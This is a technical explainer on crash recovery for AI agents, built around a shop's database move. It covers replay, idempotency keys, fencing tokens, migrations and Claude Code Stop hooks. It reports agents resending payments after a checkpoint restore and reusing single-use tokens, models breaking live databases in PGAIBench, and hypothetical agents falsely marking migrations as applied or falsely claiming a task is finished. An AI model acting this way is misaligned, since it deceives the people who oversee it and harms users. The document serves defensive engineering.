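| Cloudflare | The undo continues, unless a handler itself calls a model | The service restarts, rebuilds the handlers and continues |

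DART isn't in the table because Yang and colleagues tested how it recovers from failed steps, not what happens if DART itself crashes.

Cloudflare's service rebuilds the handlers by running the workflow's code again. When it reaches a completed step, it reads the saved result instead of repeating the step, so the owner doesn't pay again. Kavitha and colleagues still advise giving refunds their own idempotency keys, in case a refund runs twice.

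RAC also logs each action it has compensated, so another program could resume the undo from there, but the published procedure doesn't include such a program. RAC normally runs inside the agent's own framework and can stop when the framework does. For agents written in other programming languages, Perera and colleagues suggest running the recovery manager as a separate service. An undo that had already begun could then continue after the agent stopped running. But if the agent stopped while it was still copying orders, no tool would report an error, so the recovery manager wouldn't start.

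## Resuming an operation after the agent crashes

Cloudflare's service can continue an interrupted undo because it saves the result of each step. The same method can carry an operation forward, so that the shop's owner ends up with a finished move instead of a refund. Durable execution means running a workflow from a saved record of its steps, so that another process can continue it after a crash. For each step, the harness does three things:

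1. It records the intent, including the tool, the inputs and any idempotency key, in storage that survives the agent.
2. It makes the call.
3. It records the result.

After a crash, a new process runs the workflow's code from the beginning but reads saved results instead of repeating calls that already finished. Engineers call this replay, and Cloudflare's service works this way. Replay ends at the first step without a saved result, and the process executes the workflow normally from there.

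Suppose the shop's agent crashes between steps 3 and 4.

| Step | Saved in the record | What the new process does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new orders | Intent and result | Reads the result |
| 2. Copy 10,000 orders | Intent and result | Reads the result |
| 3. Charge 50 dollars | Intent, key and result | Reads the result, without charging again |
| 4. Point the shop to the new database | Nothing | Makes the call for the first time |

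The new process then carries out steps 5 to 7. The owner pays once, and nobody has to copy the orders again.

A long step needs more than one entry in the record. Suppose an agent is copying 10,000 orders and crashes at order 6,500. If the record contains only the intent to copy, the new process has to start from the first order. If the harness copies in batches of 1,000 and saves a result after each, the new process repeats at most one batch.

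Better models don't remove the need for such a record. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested several model families, and the benefits of saved state were among its most stable results.

### The gap between a call and its record

If the shop's agent crashes slightly earlier, the payment service may have charged the owner while the record contains only the intent. A crash just before the call leaves the same record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as an interval that "cannot be closed". The system can't infer from a missing result that the call succeeded, so it has to send the request again, which is safe only if the new attempt uses the same idempotency key as the first.

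Saving the result before making the call doesn't help, because a crash between the two would leave a record of a charge that never happened. The gap disappears only if a step changes the same database that holds the record, because the change and its result can then commit in one transaction.

*Nexus* (2026) describes a test in which an agent crashed after an outside service had committed the third of six stages but before the agent had returned. The test covered four recovery set-ups with six runs each, and all 24 runs eventually produced the correct output. But the service contained 174 entries instead of the expected 144, or six per run. Checking only the final output would have missed the 30 duplicates.

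In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested which safeguards matter by removing them from a runtime, the software that runs an agent's actions. The full version kept a ledger of intents and results, used idempotency keys, and looked up unclear outcomes after a crash.

| Version | Repeated effects | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No ledger of actions or keys | 117 of 200 crash and replay cases | No reliable record to recover from |
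| Keys, but no ledger | None | 200 of 300 recoveries succeeded; 170 of 170 effects had no completion record |
| Keys and ledger, but no look-up after a crash | None | All 100 crashes after an effect stayed unresolved |
| Full version | None | 300 of 300 recoveries succeeded |

Keys prevented duplicates, but the runtime couldn't determine from them which steps were finished. The shop could end up with a single correct charge and a move left unfinished.

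The full version ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the unprotected one. The slowdown would probably be smaller for real agents, because Xu replayed saved model responses, which left out the time a model takes to answer. The runtime also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence. When Xu caused writes of that evidence to fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved.

### Why replay can't ask the model again

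An ordinary program usually takes the same path when given the same inputs, so replaying them after a crash brings it back to where it stopped, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, because of rounding differences in the processors. The company hosting the model may also have changed it since the first run. *NovaFabric* (2026) therefore treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment, not a replay.

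Suppose the new process has the model plan the shop's move again, and the model now plans to charge the fee before copying the orders. The second action is now the charge, but the second saved result is from the copying. A harness that matches results to actions only by position would return "10,000 orders copied" as the result of the charge.

The harness therefore has to save each model output before acting on it, and read that output from the record during replay. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out the conditions for a faithful replay:

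- The task, the code and the settings stay the same.
- Apart from the model and outside services, the software behaves the same way when it gets the same inputs.
- The record contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
- The system returns a saved result only after checking that both its position and the request match.

The model doesn't have to be predictable. *Chronicle* (2026) reports replaying six recorded failures in full without calling the model, with identical results across 20 repetitions. Both projects use replay for debugging, but resuming an operation depends on the same conditions.

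The first condition causes problems after a crash. If a bug in the harness caused the crash, the developer will want to fix it before resuming, and the fixed code may make different calls. If a saved model output triggered the crash, replaying it may trigger the crash again. The developer can discard the end of the record and let the model answer again, but that is safe only if the discarded part had no side effects outside the agent's control.

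### When a restored agent repeats an action

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are snapshots of an agent's state from which it can restart. A checkpoint saved before the shop's charge has no record of it. If the harness restores that checkpoint and prompts the model to continue, the model writes the charge request again, possibly with a new key.

Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when an agent is restored to a checkpoint from before a bank transfer it has already made. They used Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that detected duplicate transfers by their identifiers. In all ten trials with a restore, the agent made up a new identifier and sent the money again, so the bank didn't catch the duplicate. In ten trials without a restore, there were no duplicates. A dishonest payee who runs one of the agent's tools could collect repeated payments by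 crashing the agent after each one.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In a second test, an agent received a single-use token to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, someone restored the earlier state and directed the agent to delete another customer's data with the same token. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only the token's signature, but a server that kept a list of used tokens rejected the token.

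The experiment mentioned earlier, in which retries carried new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries, comes from *When to Cross the Rubicon* (2026), by Mohammadi, Klein, Arora and Bindschaedler. According to *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, they proposed that the runtime should control each operation's identity. They also used 30 live runs to show that an agent's report of completion can hide duplicates.

The Rubicon study also found that τ²-bench's scoring program accepts a duplicated refund. Perera and colleagues used τ²-bench to compare RAC with SagaLLM, so some of the runs they counted as successes may have contained duplicates.

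Faithful replay avoids the problem because it takes the original request and key from the record. A harness that restores checkpoints must keep its record of outside actions separate from them, so that restoring the agent doesn't erase the record. After a restore, the harness must also detect when a newly written request repeats an old one.

ACRFence would have a second model compare each new call with the log. If the new call means the same thing as a logged one, ACRFence returns the saved response. If it differs, for example in its recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but not ACRFence itself, and acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call.

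### Noticing a dead agent and replacing it

After an agent crashes, a process has to read the operation's record and continue from there. The system first has to detect that the agent has stopped, usually with heartbeats and a lease. A heartbeat is a short message that a running process sends at regular intervals. A lease gives one process the right to work on an operation for a limited time, and each heartbeat renews it. If the heartbeats stop, the lease expires and another process can take over.

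The harness should send the heartbeats, because a model may spend minutes on one answer. But the heartbeats will then continue even if the model hangs, so the harness also needs a limit on how long an answer can stall. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery*, from the manual for its agent framework, describes a watchdog for stalled output.

An agent that stops sending heartbeats may not have crashed. Its machine may have frozen, or its network connection may have failed. If it resumes after a replacement has started, two agents will be working on the same operation.

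A fencing token prevents the old agent from acting. It is a number that goes up with each new lease. Agents attach their token to every request, and a service rejects any request whose token is lower than the highest it has received.

In the following timeline, a lease lasts 30 seconds and its holder renews it every 10 seconds. Agent A has completed steps 1 to 3.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
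| 12:00:00 | Agent A renews its lease, with token 7 |
| 12:00:04 | A's machine freezes just before A sends the request for step 4 |
| 12:00:30 | A's lease expires |
| 12:00:31 | Agent B gets a new lease with token 8 and registers the token with the settings service |
| 12:00:40 | B tests the new database, which rejects the shop's connection |
| 12:01:10 | B, still renewing its lease, has refunded the fee, discarded the new copy and reopened the shop on the old database |
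| 12:01:15 | A's machine recovers, and A asks the settings service to point the shop to the new database, using token 7 |
| 12:01:15 | The settings service rejects the request because 7 is lower than 8 |

Without the token, A's request would have left an open shop pointing to a deleted database. A couldn't have prevented this by checking its lease first, because its machine could freeze between the check and the request. B needs to register its token with the settings service before doing anything else, because the service can reject token 7 only after it has received token 8.

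After A froze, the shop stayed closed for 26 seconds before anyone could take over. A shorter lease would reduce this delay, but a healthy agent could then lose its lease because of a brief network fault.

Fencing tokens work only with services that check them, and an outside payment service may not. Suppose A had sent the charge just before freezing, and the request was still in flight when B took over. B's new lease wouldn't stop that request, so B would need to resend the charge with A's idempotency key. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore distinguishes keys, which identify repeated requests, from tokens, which identify outdated senders.

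*AID-Guard* (2026) describes another option, the delivery fence. Before B sends a new request, the service permanently closes A's old one so that the old request can't take effect later. B can then find out for certain whether A's request had already gone through. The service has to support closing requests and keep a record of those it has closed.

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested what happens when several processes simultaneously resume the same LangGraph run and nothing limits it to one process. The run had paused before an action that needed a person's approval. Typically, each process carried out the action, so a single approval could trigger it once per process. Two processes on separate machines duplicated the action in all ten repetitions.

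Khan fixed this by requiring a process to claim the approval in a shared database before running anything. One process then continued, the others got an error, and the action happened once in every repetition. Such a claim also needs a way to expire or pass to another process, so that the operation can continue if the process holding the claim crashes.

### Restoring the agent's files and context together

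Replay returns an agent to the point where it stopped, but that may be a bad place to continue from. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent go further back by saving matching checkpoints of its context and its workspace, the folder of files it is working on. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong.

AgentRewind then ends the process and starts a new one. The new process reads the earlier model outputs and tool results from the log, restores the files and adds the note before calling the model again. Each rewind works much like a planned crash and recovery, although the experiments didn't test sudden crashes.

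Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Start over, with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not rewinding at all. This fits Pakhomov and colleagues' finding that agents do badly when their history doesn't match the actual state of their environment.

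The size of the benefit depends on the test. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. In the main test, a checker named the first unmet requirement after each failed submission, which helped agents notice that they were stuck. An agent in ordinary use may not get this feedback.

AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the workspace. If the shop's agent rewinds from step 4 to step 2, the charge remains on the owner's card but disappears from the agent's restored context. Unless the note includes the charge, the agent may well charge the card again. Before allowing a rewind, the harness should check its separate record for outside actions that the rewind would remove from the agent's history.

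### Matching intents with receipts

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that saves an intent before contacting an outside service, rechecks the agent's permissions just before sending the request, and then records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. After a crash, the runtime compares unfinished intents with whatever evidence is available.

| Evidence after the crash | What Agent libOS does |
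|---|---|
| No saved intent | Treats the call as never sent |
| An intent, and proof that the call never started | Cancels the intent and restores any unused permission |
| An intent, and the call may have started | Marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't resend the request |

In the third case, Agent libOS can look for a receipt, such as the payment service's record of the charge, if developers have set up a way to do so. If it finds no conclusive evidence, it marks the task as needing attention. It also treats a single-use permission as used, which protects against the kind of reuse that Zheng and colleagues demonstrated.

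After a crash, Agent libOS first checks unfinished external actions, then settles the permissions reserved for them, and only then resumes tasks. If it released the permissions first, an agent could reuse one for an action that had already happened. A lease allows only one runtime at a time to write to the stored state, and Agent libOS applies a form of fencing to tasks left over from an earlier run.

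Zhang killed the worker process at six points in an operation and used a separate ledger to count the calls that reached the service. All six tests passed, with no call sent twice. In another test, Agent libOS found and resolved 1,000 pending actions among 100,000 saved ones. These tests used simulated services, so they don't measure how often real services provide usable receipts.

This caution keeps Agent libOS from charging the owner twice, but if the charge's outcome stays unknown, the shop remains closed until a person responds. If the payment service reliably honours idempotency keys, resending the charge with the same key would be safe and would let the move continue.

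### What current tools guarantee

Khan compared the advertised and actual behavior of agent frameworks when they resume work. The versions tested date from July 2026, so later releases may behave differently.

| Framework | What its documentation promises | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Successful steps don't run again | A finished step with a saved result ran again after a crash |
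| CrewAI 1.15.2, restoring a checkpoint | Completed work doesn't run again | A completed step ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting for outside input | Earlier work in the same step may run again, so users must make it safe to repeat | It behaved as documented |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Interrupted runs can resume | It refused to resume after a crash in the middle of a step |

LangGraph did avoid repeating finished work after a planned pause, so testing only pauses would make it seem safer than it is. In CrewAI, the step's outside effect happened twice, but the workflow's own counter still ended at the correct total, so only Khan's separate ledger showed the duplicate.

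Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found none that enforced exactly-once behavior for tool calls. Cloudflare's framework makes chat turns recoverable by default. If the process stops while the model is answering, the framework saves the partial output and can schedule a continuation. But continuing the conversation doesn't show whether an interrupted charge went through, so the charge still needs an idempotency key or a status look-up.

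Dedicated workflow engines have the same limit when they call outside services. Temporal's *Distributed Transaction Patterns* leaves the compensating actions for those services to developers. Zhang notes that a formal proof for Microsoft's Durable Functions also excludes outside calls, because retrying them can cause duplicates.

Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* argues that agent frameworks mostly save periodic snapshots and leave it to the caller to resume. Restate sells a competing engine, so it has an interest in drawing this distinction, but it matters for the shop. If the agent's server crashes after step 5 and no other process is responsible for resuming the run, the shop stays closed even if the snapshot is perfect.

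## Migrations that must be finished or made safe to pause

The shop's move is a migration, a change that moves stored data to a new place or layout. Other programs usually keep using the data during a migration, so one that stops midway can do harm even if it loses no data.

Suppose the shop stores order totals in dollars, and an agent has to convert them to cents. The data and the shop's software both have to change. If the software runs on several servers, engineers usually update them one at a time, so old and new code run side by side for a while. The table shows what each version would display for a 50-dollar order.

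| | Total stored as 50 (dollars) | Total stored as 5000 (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Old code, which expects dollars | 50 dollars | 5,000 dollars |
| New code, which expects cents | 50 cents | 50 dollars |

Neither wrong total causes an error message, but other changes fail more visibly. Liquibase's *What is Expand-Contract Pattern?* notes that renaming a column in one step works in a system without live traffic but breaks immediately if old and new code are both running.

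If a conversion of order totals from dollars to cents stops after 6,000 of 10,000 orders, the next agent can't tell which totals are already in cents. A total of 5000 might be a converted 50-dollar order or an unconverted 5,000-dollar one. Starting again from the first order would multiply the 6,000 converted totals by 100 a second time.

Engineers can avoid this by making the whole change at once, so that no program encounters an intermediate state, or by making every intermediate state safe.

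### Schema changes inside a transaction

PostgreSQL allows most changes to a database's schema (the layout of its tables) inside a transaction. In an example from the PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL*, someone creates a table, adds a row and rolls back, and the table no longer exists.

According to MySQL's *15.1.1 Atomic Data Definition Statement Support*, each schema change is atomic but not transactional. A single command either completes or rolls back, even if the server halts partway. But it commits any open transaction first, and most of the schema-change commands that MySQL lists commit again when they finish. A migration with several schema changes therefore has several commits.

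A safer version of the shop's conversion puts the cents in a new column. It has three commands: add the new column, fill it in, and delete the old one. The table shows what remains if the server crashes, assuming PostgreSQL runs all three commands in one transaction and MySQL commits each separately.

| When the server crashes | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|
| While adding the new column | The original table | The original table, or one with an empty new column |
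| While filling it in | The original table | A table with an empty new column |
| Before deleting the old column | The original table | A table with both columns filled in |
| While deleting the old column | The original table | A table with both columns, or only the new one |

In PostgreSQL, the agent can run the migration again. In MySQL, a second run may fail at the first command because the new column already exists, so the agent has to work out where to continue.

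MySQL's rule can also lead a careful agent to believe it has undone changes when it hasn't. If the agent opens a transaction, changes some order totals, alters the table and then sends ROLLBACK, the totals stay changed, because altering the table committed them. MySQL's *15.3.2 Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* advises developers to keep schema changes out of their transactions for this reason.

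Even PostgreSQL's method solves only part of the problem, because the transaction covers the database but not the software on the shop's servers. If the commit removes the old column, any server still running the old code breaks immediately.

A schema change waiting for a lock can block later queries. PostgresAI (2021) recommends setting a short timeout on the wait and retrying if it expires. If the change is in a transaction, an attempt that times out leaves nothing to clean up.

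### What PostgreSQL excludes

Some PostgreSQL commands don't fit in a transaction or can't take full effect within one.

| Operation | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Creating or dropping a whole database or tablespace (a storage location) | A rollback can't reverse it |
| Building an index with the CONCURRENTLY option | It can't run inside a transaction |
| VACUUM, which clears out old versions of rows | It can't run inside a transaction |
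| REPACK without a table name, which rewrites every table the user may maintain | It can't run inside a transaction |
| Adding a value to an enum, a fixed list of permitted values | Nothing can use the new value until the transaction commits |

InfoQ's *PostgreSQL 19 Released with Online Table Repacking and Query Planning Controls* (2026) describes the new REPACK command as a way to reorganize database tables without downtime. The restriction listed in the table comes from PostgreSQL's documentation. In *REPACK (ANALYZE) within transaction block segfaults*, Houska proposed a similar restriction for REPACK with the ANALYZE option, which could crash inside a transaction.

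Under the enum rule in PostgreSQL's *ALTER TYPE*, a migration can't add the order status "refunded" and apply it to 200 orders in one transaction. It needs two transactions and could stop between them, which is harmless here because an unused status affects nothing.

Index builds cause more trouble. An index is a look-up structure that speeds up searches, and an ordinary build blocks all writes to the table until it finishes, which can take hours on a very large table. PostgreSQL's *CREATE INDEX* explains how the CONCURRENTLY option avoids this:

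1. The database adds the index to its catalog and marks it as invalid.
2. It scans the table twice, in two more transactions, and waits for older transactions to finish before each scan.
3. It waits for any remaining transactions that could still miss entries in the index, then marks the index as valid.

If a scan fails, the invalid index stays behind. Queries ignore it, but the database still updates it with every write. If the index was meant to prevent duplicates, it may still reject them. The manual recommends dropping the index and building it again.

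An agent could easily get the retry wrong by relying on PostgreSQL's IF NOT EXISTS option to make the command safe to repeat. The option skips the build if an index of that name already exists. *Stop Relying on IF NOT EXISTS for Concurrent Index Creation in PostgreSQL* describes a first attempt that times out and leaves an invalid index, and a second that does nothing because that index exists. The agent gets a notice rather than an error and may conclude that the index is ready. When it reads back the result, it has to check that the index is valid, not just that it exists.

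Many migration tools run each migration in a transaction by default, so developers have to turn this off for a concurrent index build. It makes sense to give the index build its own migration, so that a failure leaves only one thing to clean up.

### Migration records and locks

Migration tools typically keep each change in a numbered file and list the completed changes in a table in the database being migrated. On each run, the tool applies only the changes that aren't in that table.

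In PostgreSQL, a tool can commit a migration and its entry in the migration list in the same transaction, so a crash leaves both or neither. In MySQL, a crash can happen between a schema change and its entry. Some tools therefore write the entry before they start and mark it as complete at the end. If a later run finds an incomplete entry, the tool reports a failed migration and refuses to start another.

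This refusal is a lock-in because it keeps the failed migration open until someone deals with it. Later migrations usually assume that earlier ones worked. Suppose the shop had split its conversion into two files, one to fill in the cents and one to delete the dollars. If the first stopped after 6,000 orders and the tool ran the second anyway, the shop would lose the totals for the other 4,000.

The tool usually can't repair the damage itself. A person or an agent has to finish or undo the migration by hand, then tell the tool whether to count it as applied or rolled back. The tool generally doesn't check the answer, so an agent trying to get a software update through could mark the migration as applied and carry on, leaving a false success in the record. The harness should require evidence first, such as a count showing that no order lacks a total in cents. The check has to look at the data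 itself, because the catalog didn't reveal the damage in *UndoBench*'s migration task.

Migration tools also take a lock so that two runs can't change the same tables at once, for example when two servers start together and both try to migrate. Whether the lock survives a crash depends on how the tool stores it.

| Type of lock | After a crash | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A row in a table | The row stays, and later runs wait or fail until someone removes it | Someone removes it while a slow migration is still running |
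| A lock tied to the database connection | The database releases it when the connection closes | A program that shares connections can separate the lock from the run that took it |
| A lease with a time limit | It expires by itself | It expires while the migration is still running |

An agent that finds a 40-minute-old lock row can't assume the earlier run has crashed, because a long index build can hold a lock for that long. The database may also keep executing a command after the program that sent it has died. Before removing the row, the agent should check the server's list of active sessions to see whether the earlier migration is still running. It should then read the migration record, because a stale lock often means that a change stopped partway.

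### Dividing the change into safe steps

Engineers can design each intermediate state so that both old and new code work, instead of hiding these states. This method is called "expand and contract" or "parallel change". Santos credits the idea to Joshua Kerievsky in *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* and traces its explanation to a 2010 talk.

For the shop's totals, the steps would be:

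1. Add an empty column for cents. The old code ignores it.
2. Update the software to save every total in both columns, while still reading dollars.
3. Fill in the cents for older orders, in batches of 1,000.
4. Compare the two columns.
5. Update the software to read cents, while still saving both.
6. Update the software to stop saving dollars.
7. Delete the dollar column.

Hodgson (2023) describes step 2 as a dual write. In his example, one service writes blog posts and another reads them. The writing service starts saving posts in both the old and new forms, so the reading service can switch later rather than at the same moment.

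Prisma, which makes database software, notes that developers can sometimes copy the old data before they change their own software. In the shop, orders that arrived between the two steps would then have no total in cents, and the agent would have to go through the table again.

Step 3 is easy to resume. Each batch selects 1,000 orders whose cents column is empty, calculates the new totals and commits. If the agent crashes after six batches, the next run selects from the 4,000 orders that remain. The cents column itself shows which orders are done, so no separate progress record can disagree with the data, and repeating the command can't convert an order twice.

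The comparison in step 4 should find no order whose total in cents is missing or differs from 100 times the total in dollars. The comparison is worth repeating for as long as the software saves both totals, because they could stop matching after the first check. For example, a support worker might have an old script that changes only the dollar total.

### Moving the shop without closing it

The same method works for the shop's move to a new database. Unlike the original plan, the new one keeps the shop open throughout.

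| Step | Database the shop reads | Safe stopping point? | What going back would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set up an empty new database | Old | Yes | Discard the new database |
| 2. Save every new or changed order in both databases | Old | Yes | Stop saving to the new one and discard it |
| 3. Copy the 10,000 older orders in batches | Old | Yes, after any batch | The same |
| 4. Compare the two databases | Old | Yes | The same |
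| 5. Read orders from the new database | New | Yes | Read from the old one again |
| 6. Charge the 50-dollar fee | New | Yes, once the charge's outcome is known | The same, plus a refund |
| 7. Email the owner | New | Yes | The same, plus a correction |
| 8. Stop saving to the old database and delete it | New | Yes | Pivot step: there is no old database to go back to |

The deletion is still a pivot, but nothing has to follow it, so an agent that disappears after step 8 leaves a finished move.

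Step 2 is harder than it was for the order totals. Two columns in the same row can change in one command, but two databases commit separately, and a crash between the commits would leave an order in only one of them. The transactional outbox described for sagas solves this. The shop saves the order in the old database together with a note to copy it, and a separate process keeps trying until the copy succeeds. After step 5, the copying has to run in the other direction so the old database stays complete enough to go back to. The switch itself has to wait until the process has copied all outstanding orders, or the shop could briefly miss the newest ones.

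The batch copying can also overwrite live changes. Suppose the agent reads an order, and the customer then corrects the delivery address. The shop saves the correction in both databases, but the agent then replaces the corrected order in the new database with the older version. To prevent this, the agent should add only orders that are missing from the new database. If a customer changes an order that the agent hasn't copied yet, the process that copies live changes should save the whole order, not just the new address.

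Agents already take part in migrations like this. Agent Swarm's *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (2026), a vendor's account of moving its own service, describes a group of agents that wrote the software for the new database in one weekend. The company copied 24 million rows three times before the final switch at 01:44, and the first error appeared at 01:46. A team can repeat the copying as often as necessary while the service still runs on the old database, but some problems may appear only with real traffic, which is a good reason to keep the option of switching back after step 5.

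### What the extra steps cost

sysdesign-wiki's *Expand-migrate-contract (parallel change)*, an anonymous guide, puts the cost at six steps over days or weeks in place of a single change. During that time, the shop pays for two databases and saves every order twice. Open Practice Library's *Expand and Contract Pattern* describes the same redundancy in a system that replaces the names of shirt colours with exact codes and has to store both during the transition.

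The staged method may not be worth it for a small change. VirtusLab's *H.6.2 Migration Strategy* recommends a single atomic change only if people can review, test, release and reverse it as one coherent whole. A shop with 10,000 orders, one program and both order tables on one server could meet that condition. If it did, the single tool described earlier, which moves everything in one transaction while new orders wait a few seconds, would be simpler. A database that hundreds of programs use would almost certainly need the staged method.

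Staged migrations also tend to stay unfinished, because nothing breaks if nobody does the last step. VirtusLab's *H.6 Migration* counts a migration as done only when the old state is "no longer an accidental path". Until then, someone can still write a new program that uses the dollar column.

Agents could make this worse. The agent that begins a migration probably won't be running several weeks later, and its successor may find two columns for order totals with no explanation. If the successor writes a program that saves only dollars, new orders will have no total in cents, and the shop may display them wrongly. People are also more likely to forget to finish a migration when each pause is safe, because finishing is no longer urgent.

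The shop can reopen before the migration is finished if a separate record lists the remaining steps, who is responsible for them and the date for deleting the old column, with an alert if that date passes. For a week before deleting the column, the agent can withdraw other programs' permission to read it. Any program that still depends on the column will then fail with a clear error, and restoring the permission takes seconds.

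### PGAIBench: agents changing live databases

Safe stopping points protect against interruptions but not against harmful commands. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (November 2026) describes tests in which models changed live PostgreSQL clusters, each with a main server and a replica, while other work was running on them. Models acting alone broke the clusters 13 times.

PostgresAI then replayed the models' changes through a design with three roles:

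- The Analyst, a model, investigates and proposes a change but can't write to the live database.
- The Actor, which is ordinary code, rehearses each step on a copy of the cluster and applies only approved steps to the live one.
- The Auditor, another model, reviews the evidence from the rehearsal and approves the change, rejects it or sends it back.

In the replay of 391 changes, the rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful ones and approved 377 of the other 378. PostgresAI hadn't classified some of those 378 as safe or harmful, so the high approval rate mainly shows that the design seldom blocks changes that aren't known to be harmful.

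PostgresAI calls the replay retrospective and in-sample, meaning it used existing changes rather than a fresh set. With only 13 harmful cases, one more miss would have lowered the success rate from 92 to 85 percent. The company sells monitoring, database copying tools and consulting for PostgreSQL, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The failures PostgresAI highlights come from harmful commands, not from changes that stopped halfway. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score but violated an unstated rule against restarting the database in all five attempts at one task. Three of those attempts broke a live server, and the other two stopped during rehearsal. Grok 4.7 deleted indexes that looked unused on the main server, although a second server needed them for its queries. The figure of 12 in 13 therefore provides little evidence about protection against half-finished migrations.

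Rehearsals can also mislead the reviewer if the copy is too small. GLM-5.3 approved a change that had finished quickly on a small table but could lock a large one for much longer. The change made a column required, which the shop might want for its totals in cents. PostgreSQL lets developers add such a rule in stages. They first apply it to new rows only, then have the database check the older rows in a separate command. Even the first command needs a brief lock.

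The division of roles could still help with interruptions. If the Analyst crashes or changes course while drafting a migration, the live database is unchanged. But the Actor could stop between two approved steps, so the Auditor should also check that the database can safely stay as it is after each step.

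## When the agent changes course or a person orders it to stop

An agent may also stop between two steps on its own or because a person tells it to. If the agent tries to quit while the shop is closed, the harness can block it. But if the owner orders the stop, blocking it would take control away from the person the agent works for, so the harness has to reach a safe end another way.

### Refusing to end a session

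To refuse, the harness needs a record of open operations that the agent can't edit. When the agent closes the shop, the harness adds an entry for the move. It then ends the session only in one of three cases:

- The agent has finished the move, and the harness has checked that the shop is open on the new database.
- The agent has undone the move, and the harness has checked that the shop is open on the old database and the fee is back on the owner's card.
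- The agent has handed the move over, and another process or a named person has accepted it.

A handover shouldn't count as complete until somebody accepts it. If the agent just emails the owner a request to reopen the shop and the session ends, the shop could stay closed until morning.

Claude Code's Stop hooks can do much of this. According to Anthropic, a hook can block the agent from stopping and give the model a reason to continue. The shop's hook could check the record and, if the move is unfinished, return "The shop is still closed. Reopen it or run the undo script." Claude Code also gives the hook a list of background tasks and scheduled wake-ups, so the hook can distinguish an agent that has quit from one that is waiting for a long copying job.

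The harness should also keep the agent from starting work that conflicts with the move. Suppose the owner asks it to merge duplicate customer records while the copying is under way. Claude Code has a hook that can reject a new item on the agent's task list and send the agent an error with the hook's message. But the hook receives only the task's title and sometimes a description, so it can't reliably determine what data the task will touch. The agent could also begin the work without listing it. A check before each tool call is stricter, because it can block any write to the orders that isn't part of the open move.

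Users can turn hooks off with a single setting, but hooks in a company's managed settings stay on unless administrators disable them there.

### Loops and false endings

A hook that refuses to let an agent stop can trap one that can't finish the job. If the agent's login has expired, it can't reopen the shop, and the hook makes it continue each time it tries to stop. Claude Code allows eight such continuations in a row, then overrides the next refusal and ends the turn, which leaves the shop closed. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent that retries the failing request after every refusal would never reach the limit and could continue until its budget ran out.

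If the agent fails repeatedly, it is better to hand the operation over to a person. The hook could count the failed attempts, alert someone after the third, and let the session end once that person has taken over.

The agent could also stop early by falsely reporting that the shop is open. Claude Code's built-in command for working toward a goal uses a Stop hook in which a model judges whether the agent has met the goal. Advani found that models tend to accept a confident closing message, so a script that loads the shop's checkout page would be a safer test. Another hook can run such a script when the agent tries to mark a task as completed, and block the change if the test fails.

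### Keeping enough time for the way out

A Stop hook can't keep an agent going after its budget has run out, because the StopFailure event fires instead and Claude Code ignores any decision a StopFailure hook returns. That hook can be an ordinary script, though, so it could still alert someone or start a program that undoes the move.

Claude Code can also wait for a usage limit to reset and then continue the task automatically. But it waits for the user to press Enter if the limit resets while the computer is asleep for more than about 30 minutes. A shop that closed in the evening might then stay closed until the owner returned to the keyboard.

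The harness can reduce this risk by reserving enough time to finish or undo the operation. The table gives assumed maximum times for the original seven-step plan. Copying takes ten one-minute batches, and a charge or refund takes up to a minute, including any retries with the same key.

| Step | Longest time | Way out once the step is done | Longest time for the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new orders | 10 s | Reopen | 10 s |
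| 2. Copy 10,000 orders | 600 s | Discard the new copy, reopen | 30 s |
| 3. Charge 50 dollars | 60 s | Refund, discard the new copy, reopen | 90 s |
| 4. Point the shop to the new database | 10 s | Point back, refund, discard the new copy, reopen | 100 s |
| 5. Delete the old copy | 20 s | Reopen on the new database | 10 s |
| 6. Reopen the shop | 10 s | None needed | 0 s |
| 7. Email the owner | 10 s | None needed | 0 s |

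Let *B* be the time left in the session, *c*ₖ the longest time step *k* can take, and *e*ₖ the longest time for the way out after it. The harness starts step *k* only if

*B* ≥ *c*ₖ + *e*ₖ

After the step, at least *e*ₖ remains, so the harness can still exit the operation safely. If 300 seconds remain when the agent tries to start copying, the harness blocks it and reopens the shop, because copying and a possible undo need 630 seconds.

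In that case, it would be better not to close the shop at all. The whole move takes at most 720 seconds (12 minutes), but the harness should start it only if at least 13 minutes are available, because the first four steps can take 680 seconds and undoing them can take another 100.

The same rule works for tokens, but a reserve of tokens is useless if the model's provider is down, so the exit procedure should run as ordinary code, which needs no tokens. The harness should also hide the reserve from the model, which might otherwise plan to use it.

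### When to go forward, go back or hold

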